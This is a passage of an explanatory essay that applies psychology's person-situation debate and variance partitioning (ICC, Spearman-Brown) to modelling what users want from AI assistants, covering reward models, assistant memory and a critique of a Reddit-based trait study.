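# Situation and Stable Trait in Modeling What Users Want from AI Assistants

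## How a preference divides into person, situation and noise

Users want different things from AI assistants. Some prefer short answers, for example, and others prefer long ones. The same user also wants different things on different days, so a request for a short answer is ambiguous evidence about the person who made it. They may like brevity in general, or they may be in a hurry, as anyone would be in their place. They may also be someone who gets unusually impatient with long text when hurried, or they may have asked on a whim.

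Psychologists faced the same ambiguity decades ago, in a dispute over how far personality predicts behavior. The dispute left them with a few terms and one equation that apply to assistants almost unchanged.

A *trait* is a disposition that a person keeps across situations and over time. A *state* is how a person feels, behaves or chooses on one occasion. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) describes states as having the same content as traits but lasting for less time. For example, an outgoing person can be withdrawn for an afternoon. A *situation* is the circumstances of an occasion, such as the task, the time pressure, the people present, the person's role and the available resources.

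Two people in the same situation can react differently. Bauditz and colleagues give the example of two commuters in one traffic jam, one frustrated and the other calmly listening to music. If each of them reacts that way in jam after jam, the difference is a *person-by-situation interaction*, the part of behavior that comes from a person's own way of responding to a particular kind of situation. The remainder is *measurement error*, which here means anything that would not recur if the same person met the same situation again. It can include real fluctuation in the person as well as faults in the measurement, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) note in *Intraclass correlation*. For example, a user with a headache may really want fewer words, but the headache's effect on that preference still counts as error.

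### The equation, with two users

Write a preference as a number, for instance the number of words a user would like in a reply. Then:

preference = overall mean + person + situation + interaction + error

The overall mean is the average over all people and situations. The person effect is a person's average minus the overall mean, and the situation effect is a situation's average minus the overall mean. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) defines the interaction as a person's score in a situation, minus the person's average and the situation's average, plus the overall mean. The mean is added because both averages contain it, so it has been subtracted twice.

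Latent state-trait theory, a statistical framework for repeated measurements, uses expected values to divide a score in nearly the same way. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait as the expected score given the person, the state as the expected score given both the person and the situation, and error as the difference between the observed score and the state. If everyone meets the same mix of situations, the trait is the first two terms of the equation and the state is the first four.

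Ana and Ben are two invented users. Suppose their wishes about length contain no error and look like this, in words per reply:

| | Server outage | Evening study | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 400 | 225 |
| Ben | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| Average of both | 100 | 350 | 225 |

Ana and Ben both average 225 words, so each has a person effect of zero, and anyone who looked only at their averages would conclude that they want the same thing. The situation has a large effect, lowering their joint average by 125 words in the outage and raising it by 125 in the evening. For Ana in the outage, the mean and the situation effect together predict 100 words. She wants 50, so her interaction is −50. Her interaction in the evening is +50, while Ben's are +50 in the outage and −50 in the evening, because Ana's preference changes more with the situation than his does.

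The share of each of these effects is its portion of the total variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The situation contributes 125² = 15,625 and the interaction 50² = 2,500, for a total of 18,125. The situation therefore accounts for about 86% of the variance and the interaction for about 14%.

Another feature is jokes. Ana would like one joke in every ten replies and Ben would like five, both during an outage and in the evening. The mean is three and the person effects are −2 and +2, so 100% of the variance is between people and the preference is a pure trait. Jokes are a trait because the gap between users is constant, even if the amounts change. If both users wanted one joke fewer during an outage and one more in the evening, Ana would go from 0 to 2 and Ben from 4 to 6. The gap would still be four and the interaction still zero, but the situation would account for 20%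 of the variance.

Whether Ana's preferences come mostly from habit or from circumstance therefore depends on the feature. It also depends on which situations the table includes. If a second evening of study replaced the outage, most of the situation's share would disappear, even though neither user had changed.

### The intraclass correlation

The usual summary of all this is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between people:

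ICC = person variance / (person + situation + interaction + error variance)

The ICC is 0 for length and 1 for jokes, or 0.8 for jokes once the outage makes everyone want them less. Liljequist and colleagues call this the "absolute agreement" version. A "consistency" version leaves the situation variance out of the denominator, so it measures only whether people keep the same order and the same distances from one another. It would be 1 for jokes with or without the outage. To interpret a published ICC, a reader needs to know which version it is.

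A low ICC does not show that situations explain the rest of the variance, because the rest also includes error and the interaction between person and situation. Bauditz and colleagues cite ICCs of .18 to .33 for momentary expressions of the Big Five personality dimensions, so most of the variance is within people, but some of that is noise. The same caution applies to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which computes ICCs for psychological profiles inferred from the posts of 1,667 Reddit users and estimates state and error variance together.

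There can still be something lasting to learn about a user whose ICC is low. Ana's ICC for length is zero, but outages consistently shorten the answers she wants far more than they shorten the ones Ben wants. With this fact and the current situation, an assistant could give her the right length every time, whereas with only her average it would give her 225 words, which she never wants.

### What it takes to tell the parts apart

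If a developer sees each user only once, Ana might ask for 50 words during the outage and Ben for 300 in the evening. The 250-word gap comes entirely from the situation, though it looks like a difference in taste. If the developer instead sees both users during the outage, Ana asks for 50 words and Ben for 150. Ana then seems to prefer shorter answers, but in the evening she wants 100 words more than Ben. Each observation is a sum of five terms, and no statistical method can recover them all from a single sum.

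Finding out whether Ana likes short answers in general or only during outages requires observing her in a second kind of situation. Data from a hundred outages would establish her figure of 50 very precisely but would not answer that question.

People also have to be observed in the same situations. Lakey describes a study in which participants reported their reactions to their own mothers, fathers and closest friends. No two participants had the same ones, so the data could not separate the effect of the situation (how a given mother would affect anybody) from the interaction (how she affected her own child in particular). Lakey allows that this is sometimes tolerable. When people judge how supportive others are, interaction accounts for 62% of the variance and agreement about the supporter for only 7%, so the merged term is mostly interaction. But for judgments of leadership, interaction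 accounts for 20% and agreement for 40%, and only data from shared situations can show which case applies. The problem is acute in logs from an assistant, since each user arrives with their own job, deadline and broken server.

The problem gets worse if nobody recorded the situations. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain that whatever is specific to an occasion then mixes the situation's general effect with the person's own response to it. They propose measuring everyone in the same known situations, more than once. In the study they use as an example, 425 participants filled in a personality questionnaire once about their life offline and once about their life online, then repeated both about 11 days later.

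How many situations are enough depends on how much the person matters in the first place. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, give the standard formula for how well an average over *n* shared situations ranks people:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + (interaction and error variance) / *n*)

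Measuring a weak trait reliably takes observations from many situations. If the person accounts for a quarter of the variance in this formula and the rest is interaction and error, reliability is 0.25 with one situation, 0.5 with three and 0.75 with nine.

Separating interaction from error requires repeated observations within a situation. With only one number for each person in each situation, Ana's −50 in the outage could reflect how she usually deals with outages or just that particular morning. Liljequist and colleagues show that a random interaction plus a random error is mathematically the same as a single noise term with the combined variance. If Ana wants about 50 words in later outages too, the −50 is interaction, and if her later requests settle around 100, it was error. Rast and Clayson also drop the usual assumption that error is equally large for everyone and in every task, which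 seems wise for users, since some are surely more erratic than others.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, collected real preferences with such repeats. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. The pictures correspond to the situations in the Ana and Ben table. Among participants told to follow their own taste, the interaction between rater and artwork accounted for 46.5% of the variance in liking for the artworks, the artwork for 15.9%, the rater for 13.2%, and error for 22.6%. Without the second session, interaction and error would have been a single share of about 69%, which could be interpreted as either personal taste or noise. For faces, the face itself accounted for more of the variance (44.7%) than the interaction did (25.7%).

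The rater's 13.2% is hard to interpret because it may reflect a general fondness for abstract art or only a habit of giving high marks. Leder and colleagues therefore compute their index of private taste with and without it. They also chose pictures with a wide range of appeal, because a set of similar pictures could exaggerate how much of taste is private. The share of error also varies. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), two rounds of ratings by the same listener correlated at 0.49 on average, and for at least one listener the correlation was slightly negative.

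### Comparisons and memories

Developers teach an assistant what people want largely through comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the prompt is about answering a professor's email on a late assignment, and a polite draft beats the advice to say you were busy. A *reward model* is a model trained on many such choices to score responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common construction: take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a prompt together with a reply. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores of replies A and B to the choice between them:

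P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Leading models now go through many rounds of this and other kinds of training.

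Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling how a person chooses between replies. Each reply has a score, a random disturbance shifts it, and the person picks the reply with the higher total. If the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the formula. The disturbance corresponds to the error term in the equation above. Because only the difference between scores matters, a rater's generosity toward every reply cancels out. However, the formula has no separate term for the person or the situation. The standard reward model receives a prompt and a reply, so its score misses whatever the prompt leaves out about Ana or her outage.

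Comparisons from many people shape the assistant for all of its users, whereas memory adapts it to one user at a time. Research systems differ in detail but follow a common cycle, which *M2A* (2026) describes in three stages: search the memory if the message calls for it, write the reply, then decide whether anything in the conversation is worth keeping. A language model reads the conversation and extracts short facts to store. The instructions in *Memory-R2* (2026) list likes and dislikes, personal details and plans among the things to store, each as a separate short statement. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) adds new facts to the store, updates existing ones where necessary, and after every 50 new facts uses a language model to merge those that are close in meaning and time. To retrieve facts, the system compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of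 a text, and picks the stored facts closest to the current query. It then adds these facts to the prompt, the text that the assistant reads before it answers. One such prompt, reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), tells the assistant to use the memories naturally and not to recite them.

After the server outage, a system like this might well store "Ana prefers short answers" as a *standing preference*, one that the assistant treats as lasting beyond the conversation in which it appeared. In terms of the equation, the system would be recording a situation effect and an interaction as a person effect, based on one observation. If the assistant uses this preference when Ana is studying that evening, she will get a 50-word answer when she wanted 400 words.

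## The person-situation debate in psychology

Storing "Ana prefers short answers" because she asked for one during an outage means inferring a lasting trait from a single act. Psychologists argued for more than two decades about when such inferences hold. The argument began with Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed the existing research and concluded that broad personality traits poorly predict what people do.

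### Mischel's ceiling of .30

Mischel looked at two kinds of correlation and found that both were low. One relates people's scores on a personality questionnaire to their behavior. The other relates their behavior in one situation to their behavior in another, as in Hartshorne and May's studies of moral character in the 1920s. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between a trait questionnaire and almost anything other than another questionnaire. Richard Nisbett, another critic of traits, raised the limit to .40 in 1980. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) points out that Mischel made an exception for cognitive abilities and styles, in which people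 probably are consistent.

A correlation of .30 between acts in two situations allows personality a much larger role than a correlation of .30 between a questionnaire and an act. The questionnaire accounts for .30², or 9%, of the variance in the act. The correlation between acts is itself a share of variance, because each act is the sum of a stable part and a changing part, and only the stable part is common to both acts. If behavior varies equally in the two situations, the correlation equals the stable part's share, 30%, which is the "consistency" ICC for single acts. Someone who knew each person's stable part exactly could predict a single act with a correlation of √.30, or about .55.

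Many psychologists took the book to mean that traits do not exist. Some four decades later, Mischel described a narrower conclusion, that researchers had looked for the coherence of personality in the wrong place. They had expected people to rank in the same order on a trait, such as conscientiousness, from one situation to the next.

### Persons and situations on one scale

Critics of traits argued that because personality accounts for so little of the variation in behavior, situations must account for most of the rest. Mischel's numbers did not support that conclusion, since the rest also includes error and the interaction between person and situation. Researchers had to measure the effects of situations directly to find out how strong they were.

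Funder and Daniel Ozer did this in 1983. Social psychologists usually reported whether an experimental condition made a significant difference, and personality psychologists reported correlations, so nobody could easily compare the two. Funder and Ozer went back to some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations and converted the results into correlations. Funder lists them in a textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*:

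| Feature of the situation | Behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an incentive | Attitude change | −.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping someone in distress | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

The last two rows come from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. All five effects come from classic studies, and they are about as large as the supposed ceiling on traits. Richard and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2003 and put the typical situational effect in a social psychology experiment at .21, with a standard deviation of .15.

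The W. W. Norton chapter also converts these correlations into rates of correct prediction. If half of all people help and half do not, and a trait score also divides people in half, a correlation of *r* allows correct predictions in 0.5 + *r*/2 of cases. A correlation of .40 therefore gives 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. An employer choosing whom to send on an expensive training program would find that improvement useful.

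This comparison also has limits, because each correlation in the table describes a single feature of a situation, at levels an experimenter chose. Comparing people who are very late with people who have an hour to spare would presumably produce a larger effect than comparing people who are slightly late with people who are on time. The table therefore cannot establish whether persons or situations matter more in general. It does undercut the inference that situations must be powerful because traits are weak, but it does not contradict Mischel's own finding that a single act is hard to predict from a trait.

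### The gain from averaging

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists should have been trying to predict people's average behavior over many occasions, not single acts. A single act depends on the person's mood, the company and chance. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, leaving whatever is stable about the person. Epstein showed for several kinds of behavior that people's averages become more reliable as they include more occasions.

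The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used on tests since the early twentieth century, gives the size of the gain. Averaging over *n* occasions leaves the stable variance as it was and divides the changing variance by *n*, provided the changes are independent of one another. Dividing the top and bottom of Rast and Clayson's reliability formula by the total variance on one occasion gives a version that needs only *n* and *r*, the share of stable variance on a single occasion:

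reliability = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With an ICC of .25, the reliability of an average is 0.75/1.5 = .50 over three occasions, 2.5/3.25 = .77 over ten, and 7.5/8.25 = .91 over thirty. This reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate averages of *n* occasions each. A trait can therefore look weak to a researcher who compares single acts and strong to one who compares monthly averages, even if both study the same people behaving in the same way.

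Diener and Larsen compared both levels. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm the students rated how they felt and noted what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen then correlated the students' averages for the first three weeks with those for the last three, and their averages from work with those from recreation. They used the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to estimate the correlations between single occasions. The figures below include their correction for measurement error.

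| Rating | First and last three weeks, averaged | Same, single occasions | Work and recreation, averaged | Same, single occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | .99 | .87 | .98 | .67 |
| Positive feelings | .95 | .48 | .77 | .11 |
| Feeling energetic | .70 | .10 | .47 | .03 |
| Physical activity | .66 | .08 | .54 | .04 |
| Sociability | .35 | .03 | .01 | .00 |

The reversed formula is r = R / (n − (n − 1)·R), where *R* is the correlation between averages. The published figures fit *n* = 21, the number of days in three weeks. For energy over time, this gives .70 / (21 − 20 × .70) = .10. Since the students reported twice a day, the estimates for a single report would be even lower.

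Only life satisfaction, a judgment about one's life as a whole, is consistent from one occasion to another. Epstein's point holds for most of the other measures, whose correlations are near zero between single occasions but substantial between averages across occasions.

Sociability is different, because how much students wanted company at work did not predict how much they wanted it in recreation. Their averages were reliable within each setting (the averages for odd and even days correlated at .82 for work and .80 for recreation), but the averages for the two settings correlated at only .01. Measuring more occasions would have made both averages more precise, but would not have produced a general trait of sociability. Even the separate tendencies were not entirely stable, since sociability at work in the first three weeks correlated at only .29 with sociability at work in the last three.

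In response to evidence that behavior is stable over time, Mischel argued that people may behave the same way from month to month without having a broad trait, because they live in stable surroundings where the same acts keep bringing the same rewards. Diener and Larsen checked this against 32 of their ratings and found that the ratings that were most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations (r = .81). This correlation would be surprising if stability came entirely from the surroundings, since changing the surroundings should then disturb the stable responses as much as the others.

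### Traits as distributions of states

William Fleeson addressed the disagreement by measuring how much people vary around their own averages. He used experience sampling, in which people report their current behavior several times a day as they go about their lives. In a typical version, they carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual they are being on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings for each trait form a distribution that shows how often the person acted at each level.

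*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (Fleeson, 2001) reported the main results, which came from three such studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical person regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. Fleeson's 2004 summary, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, adds that the typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from one another. It also varied as much as emotions, which most people think of as passing states. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about .9 with their averages in another.

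The Spearman-Brown formula makes the combination unsurprising. If someone reports five times a day for a week, the weekly average includes 35 reports. With the ICCs of .18 to .33 that Bauditz and colleagues cite, the formula predicts correlations between weeks of .88 to .95.

Suppose the ICC for extraversion is .25, Ben's average is one standard deviation above the general average, Ana's is one below, and their states follow a normal distribution. If one moment is picked at random from each of their lives, Ben will be acting more extraverted than Ana about 79% of the time. If ten moments from each are averaged, Ben's average will be higher more than 99% of the time.

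In Fleeson's account, then, a trait is the whole distribution of a person's states, including its spread as well as its average. Fleeson found that how much a person varied was itself a stable characteristic. For extraversion, it partly reflected how strongly the person reacted to situational cues relevant to that trait. Diener and Larsen had similarly found that students who changed little between work and recreation also tended to change little between being alone and being in company.

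A distribution of behavior describes what someone does without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore adds a second, explanatory part to traits, the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce the states. On this view, "extraverted" refers to both a distribution of behavior and the mechanisms in the person that produce it.

Fleeson concludes that the situation side was right about single acts, which traits predict poorly, and the person side was right about averages over weeks or longer, which traits predict very well. Predicting averages depends on the mix of situations staying similar, as it usually does from one week of a student's life to the next. If the students in Diener and Larsen's study had spent the first three weeks only working and the last three only relaxing, their average sociability in the first half would probably not have predicted their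 average in the second.

### If-then patterns

Averaging also discards information. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare it to a meteorology that studies only climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone who looked only at such averages would never learn what makes the weather change. They proposed that a person's behavior varies across situations in a stable pattern, which they describe as a set of if-then rules. For example, two children may have the same average level of aggression even though one becomes aggressive if an adult gives a warning and the other if a peer is friendly.

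Testing this required a great deal of observation. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright had worked at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They did not define situations by place, such as the dining hall or the woodworking class, because a habit tied to a woodworking class is of little use anywhere else. They first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and looked for the conditions that people attached to their descriptions ("when someone teases him about his glasses"). Two features stood out: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. From these they chose five situations to record:

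- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult excluded the child from an activity for a while
- a peer approached the child in a friendly way
- an adult praised the child

They then scored each child's behavior in each situation relative to the other children's behavior in the same situation. This removes the effect of the situation itself. Children are generally more aggressive when teased than when praised, but the scores show only whether a child was more aggressive than others when teased. A child's scores for the five situations make up the child's profile. To test whether the profiles were stable, the researchers computed each one twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions. This correlation depends only on the profile's shape, not on how aggressive the child is overall, so it isolates the interaction in the equation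 for Ana and Ben.

If personality consisted only of traits, the shape would be noise and the average correlation would be zero. Mischel and Shoda report averages of .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk, all statistically significant. Individual children varied widely. For verbal aggression, one child had a correlation of .89 and another .49. Across only the three unpleasant situations, the averages were .48 for verbal aggression and .45 for compliance, but those for whining (.08) and helpful talk (.20) were no longer significant.

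A reanalysis of an earlier study suggests that people have some sense of these patterns in themselves. Observers at Carleton College had recorded how conscientiously 63 students behaved in classrooms, dormitories, the library and elsewhere. Students who called themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if-then profiles had an average stability near .5, while the profiles of students who called themselves inconsistent had almost no stability. People who call themselves consistent may mean that they react the same way whenever they face the same situation.

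To explain the patterns, Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a network of mental units: how a person interprets events, what they expect, feel and want, and what they can do. A situation activates some of these units, which activate others, so behavior can change while the network stays the same. Two people in the same room can also be in different psychological situations if one hears a remark as criticism and the other hears it as a joke.

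Funder doubts that much can be concluded from if-then profiles. In a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff, general dispositions had a stability of around .80, while if-then "signatures" had a stability of about .30. Funder alludes to the similarity between the second figure and the .30 correlation that critics had cited against broad traits. Another objection is that if-then traits can be subdivided indefinitely. Mary is dominant at work but not at home, except perhaps about money. Each refinement makes the description more accurate but less explanatory. Saying that Mary is dominant in meetings because she tends to be dominant in meetings is circular, whereas a broad trait makes predictions about new situations that could prove wrong. This objection matters less when the purpose is prediction, since a narrow rule that predicts well is useful even if it explains little.

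The gap between .80 and .30 is partly statistical. As Funder acknowledges, an if-then pattern is what remains after subtracting the general disposition, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose the person and the person-situation interaction each contribute a variance of 1, error adds a variance of 3 to each observation, and researchers observe each person six times in each of five situations. A person's overall average includes 30 observations, so its error variance is 3/30 = 0.1 and its reliability is 1/1.1, or .91. Each point in the if-then profile averages only six observations, so its error variance is 3/6 = 0.5 and its reliability is 1/1.5, or .67. The pattern therefore looks less stable than the disposition, even though both contribute the same variance.

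### How large the interaction is

Stability coefficients do not reveal how much of behavior the if-then patterns account for. Variance partitioning, the method applied to Ana and Ben above, does. Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt introduced the approach in the 1960s with a questionnaire about anxiety in specific situations, such as setting off on a long car trip or receiving a summons from the police. Lakey's review, *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, collects results from this and later work:

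| Measure | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety around particular people | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Big Five traits, Van Heck and colleagues | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Big Five traits, Hendriks | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Supportiveness of others | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| Leadership of others | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Team video game, self-rated performance | 23% | none | 74% |
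| Team video game, objective performance | 63% | none | 35% |

In several rows the "situations" are other people. For example, group members rate one another, and the interaction is what remains of Ana's anxiety around Ben after accounting for how anxious she generally is and how anxious he generally makes people.

The interaction is at least as large as the person effect in seven of the eight rows. The exception is objective performance in the video game. The shares vary too much for any single figure to describe behavior in general, and they also depend on the measure. In the video game, each player teamed up with three others in turn. The players' own ratings of performance depended mostly on who was playing with whom, whereas the objective scores depended mostly on individual skill.

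### Strong and weak situations

Psychologists call a situation *strong* when it makes clear to everyone how to behave, as a funeral does, and *weak* when it leaves people free to follow their own inclinations, as an evening among friends does. Traits should predict behavior better in weak situations, where people have more room to differ.

A strong situation makes people behave more alike, but a situation can also have a large effect by shifting everyone's behavior equally, which leaves the differences between people intact. Suppose Ana makes two jokes an hour among friends and Ben makes six, and neither makes any at a funeral. The situation then accounts for 67% of the variance, and the person and the interaction for 17% each. The interaction is as large as the person effect even though Ben never jokes less than Ana. Some of the interactions in Lakey's review could be of this kind, with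 no personal if-then pattern behind them. The camp profiles are less open to this explanation because the researchers rescaled each situation to have the same spread.

Work is plausibly a stronger situation than recreation, though Diener and Larsen did not measure situational strength. They had about 28 reports per student from each setting. Students' cheerfulness in the first three weeks correlated with their cheerfulness in the last three at .90 in recreation and only .27 at work. For positive feelings, the correlations were .83 and .58. Productivity, however, was slightly more stable at work (.75 against .69), and physical activity was about equally stable in both settings. The idea of situational strength therefore fits the students' moods better than their productivity or physical activity.

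### Recent studies of how people react to situations

Current research treats a person's reactions to situations as measurable characteristics called contingencies. A contingency is the link, within one person, between a feature of the situation and the person's state, such as how much more outgoing someone becomes as the company grows livelier. *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, by Kuper, Breil and colleagues, examines the basic properties of how contingencies differ between people. Its five studies collected 32,052 reports from 952 participants, or about 34 per person, which illustrates how much data it takes to study people's reactions rather than their averages.

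In daily life people also choose their situations, which makes their reactions hard to compare. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* avoids this problem by showing everyone the same material. In one online study, 622 people responded to 62 pictures of situations, and in another, 818 people responded to 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. The interaction between person and situation was large, and people differed considerably in how their responses depended on features of the situation. But interactions between a specific trait and a specific feature were very small or absent, so people's scores on a Big Five questionnaire give little indication of how their reactions will differ.

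Bauditz and colleagues combined a controlled study with a natural one. In the first, 189 people took part in standardized online group discussions, so differences in how they saw the situation came mainly from their own interpretation. In the second, 1,596 people reported on their everyday lives, including whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing. Both studies found small to medium associations between people's states and their perceptions of the situation. In everyday life, some of these associations grew, shrank or reversed depending on the company, place or activity. An association measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

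Most of this evidence consists of people's reports about themselves. Someone who rates a gathering as lively and their own behavior as outgoing may give both ratings because they are in a good mood. In 2024, Niclas Kuper began a project, described in DFG's *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, that studies contingencies in social situations with several methods to avoid relying on just one.

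## How stable users' preferences about assistants are

The research on campers and students measured how people behave and feel. Far fewer studies measure what people want from an assistant, and none has separated the variation due to the person, the situation, the interaction between the two, and error. The study with the most relevant statistics examined Reddit posts, not preferences about replies.

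### A variance split from Reddit posts

Harry and colleagues built a dataset called Chameleon, partly to test how language models and reward models react to a user's psychological state. They picked 1,667 users from a public collection of Reddit posts dating from 2006 to 2016 and took three posts by each user, each from a different subreddit (a community devoted to one topic), for a total of 5,001 posts from 645 subreddits.

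The language model GPT-4o, not the users, answered 171 questionnaire items as if it had written the post. The answers form 26 scales, which cover the Big Five, ten values such as security and achievement, five aspects of motivation, and six kinds of risk-taking. GPT-4o answered the items twice for each post, once using word statistics from SEANCE and once using psychological patterns it had extracted from the post with a tool called LangExtract. SEANCE is a program that matches words against dictionaries of emotion and social life.

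The average ICC was .26 with SEANCE, .28 with LangExtract and .27 when the two scores were averaged. These values are plausible because they resemble the ICCs that Bauditz and colleagues cite for momentary behavior. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72 to 74% of the variance lies within persons, and they attribute it to state. But that share includes error, and the ICCs may be too high.

### What chance produces with three posts

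Suppose that users do not differ at all and that every post's score is a random draw with a variance of 1. Users' averages will still differ by luck, and the variance of an average of three draws is 1/3. Anyone who mistook this for real variance between people would calculate:

ICC = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = .25

The standard estimator avoids the mistake by subtracting the within-person variance divided by the number of posts, which here leaves 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns of the same mistake in another setting, where a naive calculation treats noisy averages as exact. The problem shrinks with more posts, and at 30 per user, chance alone would give an ICC of .03.

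Harry and colleagues name a one-way random-effects model, which normally includes the subtraction, but they give no formula for their estimator. Two details suggest that they left the subtraction out. First, they write that sampling error inflates their between-person variance, so 26% is probably an upper bound, which would not be true of a corrected estimate. Second, their 26 ICCs for the combined scores range from .252 to .299. If there were no person effect, an uncorrected ICC from 1,667 users would rarely differ from .25 by more than .02, whereas a corrected ICC could fall to zero or slightly below. Anyone with the dataset could check this inference by recomputing the ICCs.

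If the inference is right, the true share can be worked out. Call it *ρ*, and set the total variance to 1. Users' averages then have a variance of (1 + 2ρ)/3, and posts by the same user have a variance of 1 − ρ. The uncorrected ICC, *r*, is therefore (1 + 2ρ)/(4 − ρ), which rearranges to:

ρ = (4r − 1) / (r + 2)

| Scores | Reported ICC | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, combined | .252 | .00 |
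| Average of all 26 scales, combined | .273 | .04 |
| Universalism, combined | .299 | .09 |
| Highest scale, LangExtract | .31 | .10 |

Harry and colleagues point out that a lower between-person share would strengthen their conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, since 96% of the variance would then lie within persons. But psychologists have repeatedly found stable differences between people in neuroticism, so an ICC of zero more likely means that the scores fail to measure it. The data probably do contain some stable differences, because the figure for universalism is too far above .25 to be due to chance.

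### The case against noise

Harry and colleagues offer three arguments that the within-person variance is not just noise. Two of them are that the ICCs are similar across 26 very different scales, with a standard deviation of .02, and that they are similar for the two extraction methods. Harry and colleagues expect noise to produce more variation in both cases. With an uncorrected estimator, however, noise would produce the same uniformity, because the value of .25 depends only on the number of posts per user.

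The remaining argument is better: scores differ between subreddits in the directions that earlier research would predict. Posts in r/SuicideWatch score higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in a general forum, while posts in r/personalfinance score higher on security and achievement. Both extraction methods produce differences in these directions. The scores therefore contain some information about the situation, though an average over many posts can be informative even when each score is mostly error.

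In an appendix, Harry and colleagues tested whether the writing habits of different communities explain the result. They subtracted each subreddit's average from its posts' scores and recomputed the ICCs, and the mean fell only from .273 to .266. This check is informative only if the original estimate was sound. If the person share really were .27 and communities contributed 20% of the variance, removing their contribution should have raised the ICC to about .34. But if the person share is .04, the same removal would raise that share only to .05, and the uncorrected figure would go from .273 to .279.

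The most direct evidence about error is the agreement between the two methods. Across posts, the SEANCE and LangExtract versions of a scale correlate at only .06 on average, and at no more than .12 for any scale. Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher or more widely spread scores. They also report an average correlation of .71 between the two methods' 26-score profiles of the same post. Much of that agreement could arise because nearly everyone scores higher on some scales than on others, which would make even unrelated people's profiles correlate strongly. In their example profiles, a "supportive" user scores 5.69 on benevolence and 1.38 on gambling, and a "distressed" user scores 4.50 and 1.50.

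If the two methods measure the same thing equally well and make independent errors, a correlation of .06 means that 6% of the variance in each score is signal. By the Spearman-Brown formula, signal makes up 11% of the variance in the average of the two scores. A person share of 4% would then be about a third of the reliable variance. These assumptions are generous, since the same model answered both questionnaires about the same post, but the calculation shows that "26% trait" means little until measurement error is removed. The choice of scoring model may also matter. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

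Even with better scores, these data would not directly measure preferences about assistants. A post can show that its author is anxious but not whether they would want a short or long reply.

### When people judge the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the human ratings used to train assistants reflect preferences at all. They searched two datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call one person's ratings of two nearly identical items inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points.

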